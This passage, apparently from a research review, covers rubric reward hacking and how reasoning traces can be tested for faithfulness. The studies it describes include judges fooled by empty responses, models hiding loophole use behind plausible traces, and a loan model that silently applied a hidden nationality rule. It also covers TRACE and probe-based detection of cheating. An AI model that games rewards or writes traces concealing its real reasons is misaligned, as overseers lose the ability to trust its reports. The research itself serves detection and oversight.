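| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 42.6% |
| o1 | 37.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.4% | 44.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

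Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced resisting these responses with judging real ones accurately. Having the judge reason first and then vote over five attempts helped on some datasets and hurt on others. This method raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average error rate from 12.6 to 40.4 percent.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better on mathematics. On GSM8K, it cut Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average error rate over all ten responses from 87.6 percent to zero. This may be because a judge without the question can't solve the problem itself and credit the response with its own answer. Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the question only for mathematics, because judges often need it on other tasks.

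They also trained new judges, the Master-RMs, on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 in which the response was only the first sentence of a solution and the correct verdict was "no". These judges rejected nearly all the empty responses, including ones they hadn't seen in training, and were about as accurate as before on real responses.

This repair covers phrases that begin a piece of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether judges also credit phrases that usually come later, such as those announcing a check or a change of approach. A model would need these later phrases to make an empty trace look careful.

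### Changing the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts throughout training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to prevent this by ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each step. With $m_k$ equal to 1 for criteria that stay and 0 for those that go, the reward becomes

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

All attempts at a prompt are graded on the same selection of criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A stock sentence that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on training steps that leave that criterion out, while a response that is better in many ways usually still scores well.

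They trained Qwen3 models using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded responses to prompts from separate medical and science benchmarks. These are its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria ignored | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
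| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout improved the later scores by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The largest medical gain, 3 points, came with the 4-billion-parameter model. Ignoring 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping an ordinary run near its peak would have given a better science model than continuing with dropout to step 600. But developers would have to recognise the peak, and they can't do so from the training verifier's score, which keeps rising after the peak has passed.

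Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which gave better scores in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the attempts lowered the medical score to 27.0.

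A different approach is to repair the rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this by searching for defects that a model could exploit, and it presents the repair as an addition to methods like dropout.

### Criteria that a program can check

Another fix is to leave fewer judgments to the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) describes RLR³, a method for tasks that combine images and text. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time shown on a clock, a language model only extracts that value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. A separate model call judges the criteria that no program can check, such as whether a response means the same as a reference text.

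Yu and colleagues also withhold the correct value from the extractor, which might otherwise copy it. They withhold the image from both models because either could use it to work out the answer. The rubric separates essential criteria from additional ones, and a response that fails an essential criterion scores zero however many others it meets.

A test of the grader used 1,000 responses written to be defective, including some with reasoning but no final answer and some designed to fool the grader. The table shows how often the grader wrongly gave credit.

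| Grader | No final answer | Designed to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full RLR³ | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the program's check | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With the image visible | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| With the correct values visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |

All four versions were about 95 percent accurate on ordinary responses, so testing only on those would not have shown the difference. Even the full version gave credit to nearly one in five of the responses written to fool it.

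Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before this training. With RLR³ it scored 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when rewarded for right answers alone. RLR³'s advantage is small but consistent. It reflects the whole method, though, and without a comparison against an ordinary rubric, we can't tell how much the restricted grading contributed.

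### From responses to traces

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that score the final response from rubrics that score the reasoning before it. Most of the evidence on rubric hacking concerns rubrics that score the final response. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model that has no separate reasoning trace, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports experiments with the trace turned off. RLR³ comes closer to scoring the reasoning, because some of its criteria concern reasoning steps.

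Some rubrics grade reasoning traces, including the one Mang and colleagues used against miracle steps. *AutoRubric* (2025) describes a method that collects steps common to several correct solutions and rewards a trace for the share of those steps it contains. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) has the model propose its own criteria and favours those that its successful attempts tend to meet. This selection filters out irrelevant criteria, but a step can accompany success without causing it. For example, a model may write a confident final check mainly when the attempt has already gone well.

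In *LongTraceRL* (2026), the rubric reward is the share of the people, places and other entities in the correct chain of evidence that the response mentions. The paper warns that a model could simply list entities from the documents, though it doesn't measure how often this happens, and it gives the reward only when the final answer is right. Even then, a response that mentions more of the entities scores higher, whether or not the model used them to reach the answer.

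Rubric rewards are added up the same way for traces. If one criterion requires only a mention, a sentence that makes the mention earns the credit wherever it appears. Verifiers will probably also make the same three kinds of error, since grading a trace still means comparing text with a criterion. A verifier that accepts a recommendation without its reason could just as easily accept "I checked the result" when the model checked nothing. This is an inference, because nobody has measured the exploitation rate for a rubric that scores only traces.

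Exploiting a rubric could do more or less damage in a reasoning trace than in a response. A judge who compares whole responses can notice padding because it makes a response worse for the user, but padding a trace may leave the final answer just as good, so comparing answers wouldn't reveal it. On the other hand, an outcome reward alongside the rubric would discourage padding that takes the place of necessary reasoning. Grading the trace also puts training pressure on the model's private reasoning, which creates a separate risk that the model will hide misconduct.

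None of these experiments tested whether the text that earned the credit influenced the answer. Yang and colleagues found that late in ordinary training, responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. This shows that a rubric can produce empty structure in the text a user reads. To find out whether it does the same in a trace, researchers would have to change or remove parts of the trace and see whether the answer changes.

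## How can one tell whether a trace does any work?

Researchers can test whether a trace contributes to an answer in four main ways. They can cut the trace short and make the model answer, read the answer from the model's internal activity, ask an outside reader what the text reveals, or edit the text and see whether the answer changes. The results often disagree, mostly because the tests measure different things.

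### Three questions about one trace

The three kinds of faithfulness that Parekh and Goyal distinguish are temporal, logical and causal. Consider a longer solution to the pens problem:

> 1. 7 packs of 12 pens make 84 pens.
> 2. She gives away 15, so 84 − 15 = 69.
> 3. To check, 69 + 15 = 84, which matches.
> 4. So Mia has 69 pens left.

Here the writing continues after the answer is settled (the temporal question), since 69 is available by the end of line 2. The written premises support the answer (the logical question). A reader can't tell whether the written steps produced the answer (the causal question), since the model may have worked out 69 before writing anything.

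A trace can do well on one measure and badly on another. A short argument, for example, may stop as soon as the answer is settled but still be invalid. In their study of outcome rewards, Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish reasoning that affects the answer from reasoning that would lead an outside checker to it. A model can rely heavily on steps too vague to check, or write out a checkable derivation that it never used.

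| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answering | How early the model can give the answer | Whether the model would have settled on that answer without being forced |
| Probe of internal activations | Whether the answer can be read from inside the model | Whether the model uses that information |
| Outside reader | How much the text discloses | What produced the answer |
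| Editing or removing steps | Whether the answer is sensitive to that text | Whether an answer that survives did so because the step was idle or because the model repaired the damage |

### Stopping the trace early

For forced answering, a researcher splits the trace into steps, cuts it after the first one, adds an instruction to stop and answer, and records the result. The researcher then repeats this after every later step. Let $F(p, \tau_{1:t})$ be the forced answer to problem $p$ after $t$ steps and $a^\star$ the correct answer. Parekh and Goyal define the *commitment point* as the first step at which the two match:

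$$c = \min\{t : F(p, \tau_{1:t}) = a^\star\}$$

In a trace of $T$ steps, the share that comes after commitment is

$$\frac{T-c}{T-1}$$

If a trace has ten steps and the model commits at the fourth, the share is 6/9, or 67 percent. The share is 0 if the model commits at the last step and 1 if it commits at the first. A trace that never yields the right answer has no commitment point. Parekh and Goyal give it a share of 0 by convention, so a 0 in this case doesn't mean that the trace is faithful.

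This definition counts the first correct answer even if the model later changes it. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random after each of ten steps would pick the right option at least once 94 percent of the time, and more often than not within three steps. Real models don't guess afresh at every step, but the calculation shows why it matters whether the answer stays the same. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore looks for the point where the model's preference among the possible answers becomes stable. It compares that preference with the model's final answer, so it can also detect commitment to a wrong answer.

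Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also use the model's own final answer. They force an answer after every sentence and find the sentence that raises the model's confidence most. In mathematics traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The answer usually emerged in one jump, often well before the trace ended. Google's Gemma 4 reached this point after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, depending on the benchmark, while gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68 percent.

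Scalena and colleagues left out traces where the model could answer correctly without any reasoning, so the early part of each remaining trace did help. They also warn that the instruction to answer is itself an intervention, because it may push a model to settle on an answer it would otherwise have kept questioning.

### Reading the answer from inside

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something, such as the final answer, from a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute for each token) without interrupting the trace. The probe in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* could predict the final answer from activations recorded before the trace began. The researchers then pushed the activations towards a wrong answer. The model either invented false premises to support that answer, or stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Changing the activations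 changed what the model wrote, which is stronger evidence than a successful prediction.

A probe can also find information that the model may not be using. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct adds long numbers. Probes could detect whether a column received a carried 1. Dalton took pairs of problems that differed in one carry and swapped the relevant activations between them, which should have changed one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted answer for 8 of 64 pairs in the fully trained model, and another produced it for none of a separate 64. The model may still use the carry information, which could be spread across more of the network than these methods reached.

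*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses a *logit lens*, which converts activations from intermediate layers into probabilities for the next token. At each step, the researchers checked whether the correct answer had passed 30 percent probability inside the model and whether it had appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two checks gave the same result on 61.9 percent of steps. The text check is crude because it counts an answer as reached once its wording appears, even if the trace mentions it only as one option.

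To test whether the internal signal mattered, the researchers removed the part of the activations associated with the answer. In the most sensitive case, 55 percent of answers switched between right and wrong. That supports a causal role for the signal, although the researchers tried several intervention strengths and reported the largest effect.

### Reasoning Theater

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined forced answering, probes and an outside reader. The paper came from Harvard University and the interpretability company Goodfire, and appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It mainly tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

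The models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning. After each step of a trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

- A probe combined the activations from all the tokens so far. Simpler probes that read a single token did little better than chance.
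- Forced answering compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D.
- Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash read the partial trace and named the answer the model had settled on, or said that the text didn't yet show one.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the outside reader needed to see much more of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference as a *performativity rate*. They measure how steeply each method's accuracy rises over the trace, then average the difference between the slopes.

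| Model | Benchmark | Probe against reader | Forced answering against reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.417 means that the reader's accuracy was catching up with that of a probe that had little room left to improve, not that 42 percent of the steps are performative. The rate would be zero if the probe's lead over the reader stayed constant, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that the text revealed everything the probe could find.

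The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-OSS still had a substantial rate on the hard ones, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Scalena and colleagues tested other models and found that model family mattered more than task difficulty.

One trace that illustrates a high rate came from asking DeepSeek-R1 what people meant by the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned more than 90 percent confidence to one answer before the trace began, and that confidence never changed.

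Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could generally read the answer more accurately at the start of the trace in larger models, though the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were similar. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory, so the same benchmark can produce performative traces in one model and useful traces in another.

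They then looked at moments when a trace backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation. If these were purely for show, they should be as common when the model is sure of its answer as when it isn't. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and stayed there. These traces had 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, versus 4.5 in the rest, which suggests that backtracking often reflects real uncertainty. But in the abstract they make a stronger claim, that these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. That is hard to reconcile with a rate that falls by only about half in the confident traces.

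The link between backtracking and shifts in the probe's prediction is weaker from step to step. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but this pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, backtracking tended to come before the shift, and the results depended on how the researchers defined a shift. Backtracking may therefore indicate that a question was difficult for the model without indicating when its internal answer changed.

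The probe can also save computation by ending a trace once its confidence is high enough. Boppana and colleagues report that this cuts tokens by up to 80 percent on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. At particular confidence thresholds, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97 percent of its accuracy with 68 percent fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50 percent fewer on GPQA-Diamond. The skipped text can't have been essential to most of these answers.

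### Changing the steps

Edits address the causal question more directly. A researcher alters or removes a step, makes the model answer from the new trace, and compares the results. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines a metric that removes each of the $T$ steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer $a$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a \mid \tau) - P(a \mid \tau \text{ without } \tau_i)\right|$$

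A high score means the answer depends on more of the written steps. But in the benchmark the paper audits, most traces that human annotators labelled unfaithful also had wrong answers, so metrics like this one did little more than predict whether the answer was right.

Removing single steps also misses redundancy. If a trace calculates 84 in two places, deleting either calculation may change nothing, even though the model needs one of them. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, handle this by testing each step twice. They alter a step by adding small random amounts to its numbers, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. Leaving the earlier steps intact shows whether the model needs the step, and altering them shows whether the step can lead the model to its answer without their help. The *True Thinking Score* averages the two effects,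 ignoring their signs:

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_{\text{intact}}| + |E_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Suppose a check follows a complete solution. If the solution is intact, altering the check lowers the answer's probability from 95 to 93 percent, an effect of 0.02. If the solution is altered, altering the check as well lowers the probability from 60 to 10 percent, an effect of 0.50. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.26. A check that had no effect on the model's answer would score close to zero.

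Zhao and colleagues call steps with scores of 0.005 or less *decorative*. On MATH problems, these made up nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. This is good evidence that the scores identify text the model doesn't need.

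Useful and decorative steps were mixed throughout the traces, and later steps scored higher on average. This seems to conflict with the finding that answers settle early, but the method may explain some of the difference. When the researchers alter everything before a late step, a sentence that states the answer may be the only place the model can still find it. That sentence would score highly without having helped the model reach the answer.

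Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. When they changed a fifth of the numbers, the model still gave its original answer in 61 percent of runs if the changes came before the jump in confidence and in 95 percent if they came after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27 and 72 percent.

The comparison exaggerates the contrast, because when the researchers altered the early part, they also cut off everything after it, so the model couldn't use later text to correct the errors. Altering half the numbers in the late text changes 28 percent of the answers, so the late text does have some effect, at least when it contains errors.

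### Which parts of a trace help

Forced answering measures what a model can answer at a given point in its trace. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how likely the model was to reach the right answer if it kept reasoning. They let it continue freely from a partial trace 128 times and called the share of correct answers the partial trace's *potential*. If the potential rises from 20 to 70 percent over one paragraph, that paragraph got the model past something that usually stops it.

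The table describes correct traces on AIME 2024 problems that each model solved only some of the time. It shows how many made steady progress, and how many had a sharp rise in potential, a sharp fall or a rise only at the very end. Only the two Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

| Model | Steady progress | Sharp rise | Sharp fall | Very late rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
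| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Many sharp rises came from recognisable insights, such as noticing that a problem is symmetrical. Others came from arithmetic that looks easy to people but that the model often gets wrong. Sharp falls usually marked an approach that looked promising but failed. Bachmann and colleagues say that these tangents are more common in reasoning models, but Llama3.1-70B had more than twice as many as Qwen3-32B, so the table doesn't show a consistent pattern.

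A very late rise usually meant a guess. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B produced a long trace that didn't improve its chance of answering correctly, then gave the correct answer, 80, with a note that the reasoning didn't support it. The formula for steps after commitment could give a trace like this a perfect score of zero because the answer appears only at the end, even though the earlier reasoning didn't contribute to it.

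A model may need a stretch of text even if the potential stays flat across it. For example, writing out a long multiplication that the model always gets right leaves the potential unchanged, even if the model can't answer without doing so.

Useful reasoning can also help a different model. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-0.6B improved markedly when the researchers gave it the first 20 percent of a trace from Qwen3-32B, and also benefited from GPT-OSS-20B's traces. Dalton ran a similar exchange between three successive training versions of Olmo. Traces from the last version, the only one trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, gave the highest accuracy whichever version received them. These experiments show that the traces contain usable information, but not that the model that wrote them needed that information.

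Kang, Deng and colleagues (*First Try Matters*, 2025) studied what happens after a model first writes down an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and used a language model to mark every point where a candidate answer appeared. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94 percent of them correct.

More than 90 percent of the reflections between one proposed answer and the next were confirmatory, meaning they repeated a right answer or stuck with the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first proposed answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although careful checking would require the opposite.

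Reflection can still be useful despite these figures. Most checks of correct work should confirm it. When Kang and colleagues cut reflection short, they saved 24.5 percent of tokens but lost up to 2.9 points of accuracy, and a few points may be worth the extra tokens on an important problem.

### Catching a hidden shortcut

An early answer can also reveal cheating. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) assume that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than solving the problem. A model can hide the shortcut behind a long, plausible trace, but it should still be able to earn the reward when made to answer after only a small part of that trace.

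The TRACE method cuts a trace at several points, makes the model answer several times at each one, and calculates the average reward of those answers. It then plots reward against the share of the trace used and takes the area under the curve. If the average rewards at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of a trace are 0.6, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, the area is about 0.93. If they are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it is about 0.23, which suggests that the model needed most of its reasoning.

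Wang and colleagues trained models in settings with planted loopholes. In one, the prompt included the correct answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's ID. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number, and the models learned to put a minus sign in front of an otherwise normal answer. To detect cheating in the first setting, they changed the ID to a wrong answer and checked whether the model then failed.

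TRACE detected cheating better than language models that read the full traces and looked for signs of it. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. When the answer was in the prompt, TRACE came close to 1 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter reader levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader stayed below 0.1. The prompt told the coding models not to cheat, and to say so if they used the hint. But their traces justified the hinted solution as if the models had worked it out themselves, so the reader had little evidence of cheating to find.

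TRACE sets its threshold for suspicion at the average score of the model before reinforcement learning. This assumes that the original model wasn't cheating and that honest training doesn't make answers available much earlier. In these experiments, the scores of honestly trained models stayed flat. But a model that had become good at a task, or had memorised its answers, could also earn the reward early, so a high score is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. One small coding model stopped writing traces altogether, which defeated the test because there was nothing to cut.

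### Checking, explaining or padding?

Text that a model writes after it can already answer may still be useful. It may check the result or set out a derivation that a person can follow. Forced answering can't rule this out, because it measures only the effect on the answer. Scalena and colleagues suggest that later text might also adjust the model's confidence or help it answer follow-up questions.

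*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tests whether such text is useful checking. It found that 58.0 percent of the mismatches between the trace and the internal signal were steps where the signal barely moved while the reasoning continued. Across 314 problems with such steps, the model's internal answer never changed during one. This is weak evidence because the researchers selected the steps for their lack of change. In a better test, replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

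Even that result could come from a genuine check. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so deleting it makes no difference. To find out whether a check works, researchers have to introduce an error and see whether the check catches it.

Zhao and colleagues came close to doing this by altering the numbers in the working that came before a correct check. The model followed the check and recovered the right answer in one example, but ignored it and gave a wrong answer in another. So a model can write a valid check without using it. But the researchers forced these answers from edited text, and a model that wrote its own check after seeing the error might have done better.

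### From finished models to training

Most of these studies examine models after training, so they show that performative traces exist, but not that a process reward caused them. DeepSeek-R1 is a poor example of such an effect because the rules that scored its reasoning covered correct answers, format and consistent language, not whether each step looked thoughtful. Boppana and colleagues attribute performative traces more to outcome reward. They argue that it encourages a model to stay relevant and accurate, but not to be brief or to reveal a conclusion it has already reached.

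In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-4B-Base as they trained it with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and format. As accuracy rose, words associated with checking became more common, both before and after the right answer first appeared. Counting words can't separate useful checks from empty ones, but it shows that a habit of continuing to write after reaching the answer can grow without any reward for reflection.

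Comparisons between related models are also inconclusive. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. At 7 billion parameters, the share of mismatches that came after the answer had settled rose from 53.0 to 57.9 percent. At 32 billion, it fell from 57.6 to 37.4 percent, while open disagreement between the trace and the internal signal became much more common. The process behind these models combines several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a reward.

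Comparing the share of steps after commitment before and after training can also be misleading. Suppose a model writes ten steps both times, but training improves its mathematics so that it can answer after step 4 instead of step 8. The share rises from 22 to 67 percent, although the model hasn't learned to write any extra text. To show that a process reward encourages performative reasoning, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one with the process reward and one without, and compare them on problems where both need about the same amount of reasoning to reach the answer.

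## What happens to traces when only the answer is rewarded?

The copy trained without a process reward may not be an honest baseline. An outcome reward shapes the trace even though the verifier never reads it, and a trace can mislead a reader even if training never rewards disguise. In *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), Arditi and colleagues began with roughly the opposite expectation, that a reward that ignores how the trace looks would not encourage a model to disguise its reasoning. The result of a simple test somewhat surprised them.

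### Text that makes no difference

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so an irrelevant remark gets as much credit in a successful attempt as the step that solved the problem, and as much blame in a failed attempt as the mistake. If attempts with the remark succeed exactly as often as attempts without it, these effects cancel out on average. An outcome reward therefore favors text that correlates with success over text that correlates with failure, but has no consistent effect on text that correlates with neither. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a derivation from a shortcut that works equally often, like those on the science benchmarks.

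The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) compares such leftovers to vestigial organs, which evolution leaves in place after they lose their use. It mainly argues that a pattern in a trace may survive because it once accompanied high reward, whether or not the model still needs it. Even a trace that gives the true reason for an answer can be vestigial, because the model may have learned to do the same reasoning internally.

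### The loan officer

In the essay's main example, Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject invented applications for a $5,000 loan. They prompted it to judge whether the applicant would repay, but the reward followed a hidden rule: approve every Canadian and reject every American. A correct recommendation earned 2 points. The model could earn another 0.5 for using the right tags and 0.5 for answering with "approve" or "reject", but nothing for the content of its trace.

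The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 percent of its responses, barely more than the 42.8 percent before training, and usually in a summary of the application. The model adjusted its other reasons to fit the verdict. For example, one 65-year-old man's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model described this as a minor concern when the application listed him as Canadian, but as possible financial strain when it listed him as American.

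Arditi then ran a forced-answering test for the essay. With no trace, the model's recommendations matched the rule 73.6 percent of the time, or 81.3 percent if the prompt no longer asked for an analysis. The essay concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop from 99.5 percent to the unfamiliar format. But about half the applicants are Canadian, so a model that ignored nationality would match the rule about 50 percent of the time. With no trace, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over that baseline.

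Another test suggests that the trace influenced the recommendation. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the old trace and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same. A favourable trace written for a Canadian usually still led to approval when the prompt said the applicant was American.

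The two results are compatible. The model can often apply the rule directly from the prompt if it has to, but when there is a trace, the answer mostly follows the trace. Nationality influences which arguments the model writes, and those arguments largely determine the recommendation. The trace affects the answer while hiding the reason for that answer, so "vestigial" is not quite the right word for this example.

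### A race between two ways of answering

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* offers a possible explanation for why the model didn't simply write that it was approving Canadians. Training may strengthen two strategies at once: stating the rule in the trace and applying it internally. Both earn the same reward, so whichever is easier to find spreads faster. Once every attempt succeeds, the advantages are zero and the mixture of strategies stops changing.

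Arditi and colleagues found some support for this when they tried other hidden rules, based on attributes such as gender, education and income. Before training, they measured whether the model was right more often when its trace relied on the relevant attribute. Training tended to make such traces more common if the model had been right more often with them, and rarer if it had been right less often.

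Suppose the hidden rule is to approve only people who spend more than they earn. An untrained model that considers income will usually argue for the opposite decision. Suppose also that 30 percent of traces rely on income and are right 30 percent of the time, while the rest are right half the time. Traces that rely on income then get an average advantage of about −0.28, and the others get +0.12. Training therefore makes the model mention income less, even though every reward depends on income.

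Arditi and colleagues measured small changes, and they call these results preliminary because it is hard to judge whether a trace relies on an attribute. The race itself is a hypothesis, since neither they nor the essay's author tracked when each strategy developed during training. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that outcome reward made models slightly more likely to admit in their traces that they had used a leaked answer, but the improvement soon levelled off. The essay's author uses the race to explain this result too, but that explanation is also untested. The author is fairly confident in the overall picture but wouldn't be very surprised if parts of it were significantly wrong.

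One commenter doubted that useless text would survive in a model trained purely on outcomes, with a length penalty, and tested on familiar inputs. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it. But that penalty is itself a process reward, and the author warned that it could encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

The loan experiment was also limited to one small chat model, whose earlier safety training may have made it reluctant to cite nationality. The rule was simple enough to apply without any written reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about behaviour that takes several steps to plan.

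### Reasoning that fits any input

Useless text did shrink in another set of experiments. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen2.5 models as agents, which act, see the result and act again. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the average trace fell from 307 to 90 tokens over 200 training steps. In a simpler game, a choice between two professions with different payoffs, it fell from 66 to 18. When the researchers reversed the payoffs to go against intuition, the traces stayed longer, at 31 tokens.

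Traces helped in the game with professions, where a model trained to write them succeeded on 100 percent of tests with new professions, compared with 81 percent for a model trained without them. In Sokoban they made almost no difference, with success rates of 21.5 and 20.7 percent. On a version of Sokoban with different symbols, the model without traces did better, at 26.2 percent against 18.8. Some traces earned high rewards even though they described a situation that didn't match the game.

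Late in training, many traces also settled into fixed phrases, a failure that *RAGEN* calls the Echo Trap. *Escaping the Echo Trap*, by Du, Xue and colleagues, describes a similar failure in models that reflect on their answers over several turns. The models copy earlier reflections to keep their reward, then stop trying new strategies. The paper attributes this to imprecise credit assignment.

A template can be harder to spot if its wording varies. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, point out that developers often track the variety of a model's output, measured as entropy, to check that its reasoning is healthy. Let $X$ be everything the model sees before it writes a trace $Z$. The total variety of the traces has two parts:

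$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much traces vary for the same input. $I(X;Z)$, the *mutual information*, measures how much a trace reveals about which input it came from. An agent might write "I should move towards the target and avoid getting stuck" in 20 different ways. Its traces for each puzzle would vary a lot, but none would show which puzzle it was solving. *RAGEN-2* calls this *template collapse*.

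The researchers couldn't calculate mutual information directly, so they used a matching test. For each trace, they calculated how likely the model would be to write it for every prompt in the batch. *Retrieval accuracy* is the share of traces that are most likely under the prompt that produced them. With 64 prompts, traces that ignore the input would match their own prompt 1.6 percent of the time.

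In training runs without a remedy, this accuracy fell before success rates did, while entropy stayed high. Correct formatting was also an unreliable signal, since some runs had almost perfect formatting but traces that barely depended on the input. Across many runs, one estimate of mutual information correlated with success at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated with it at between −0.11 and −0.14.

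A correlation of 0.39 allows many exceptions, and a trace can describe the right puzzle without helping to solve it. In a comparison of ways to select training data for Sokoban, selecting by length gave a retrieval accuracy of 91 percent but a success rate of only 16 percent. The most successful setting had a success rate of 45 percent and a retrieval accuracy of 36 percent.

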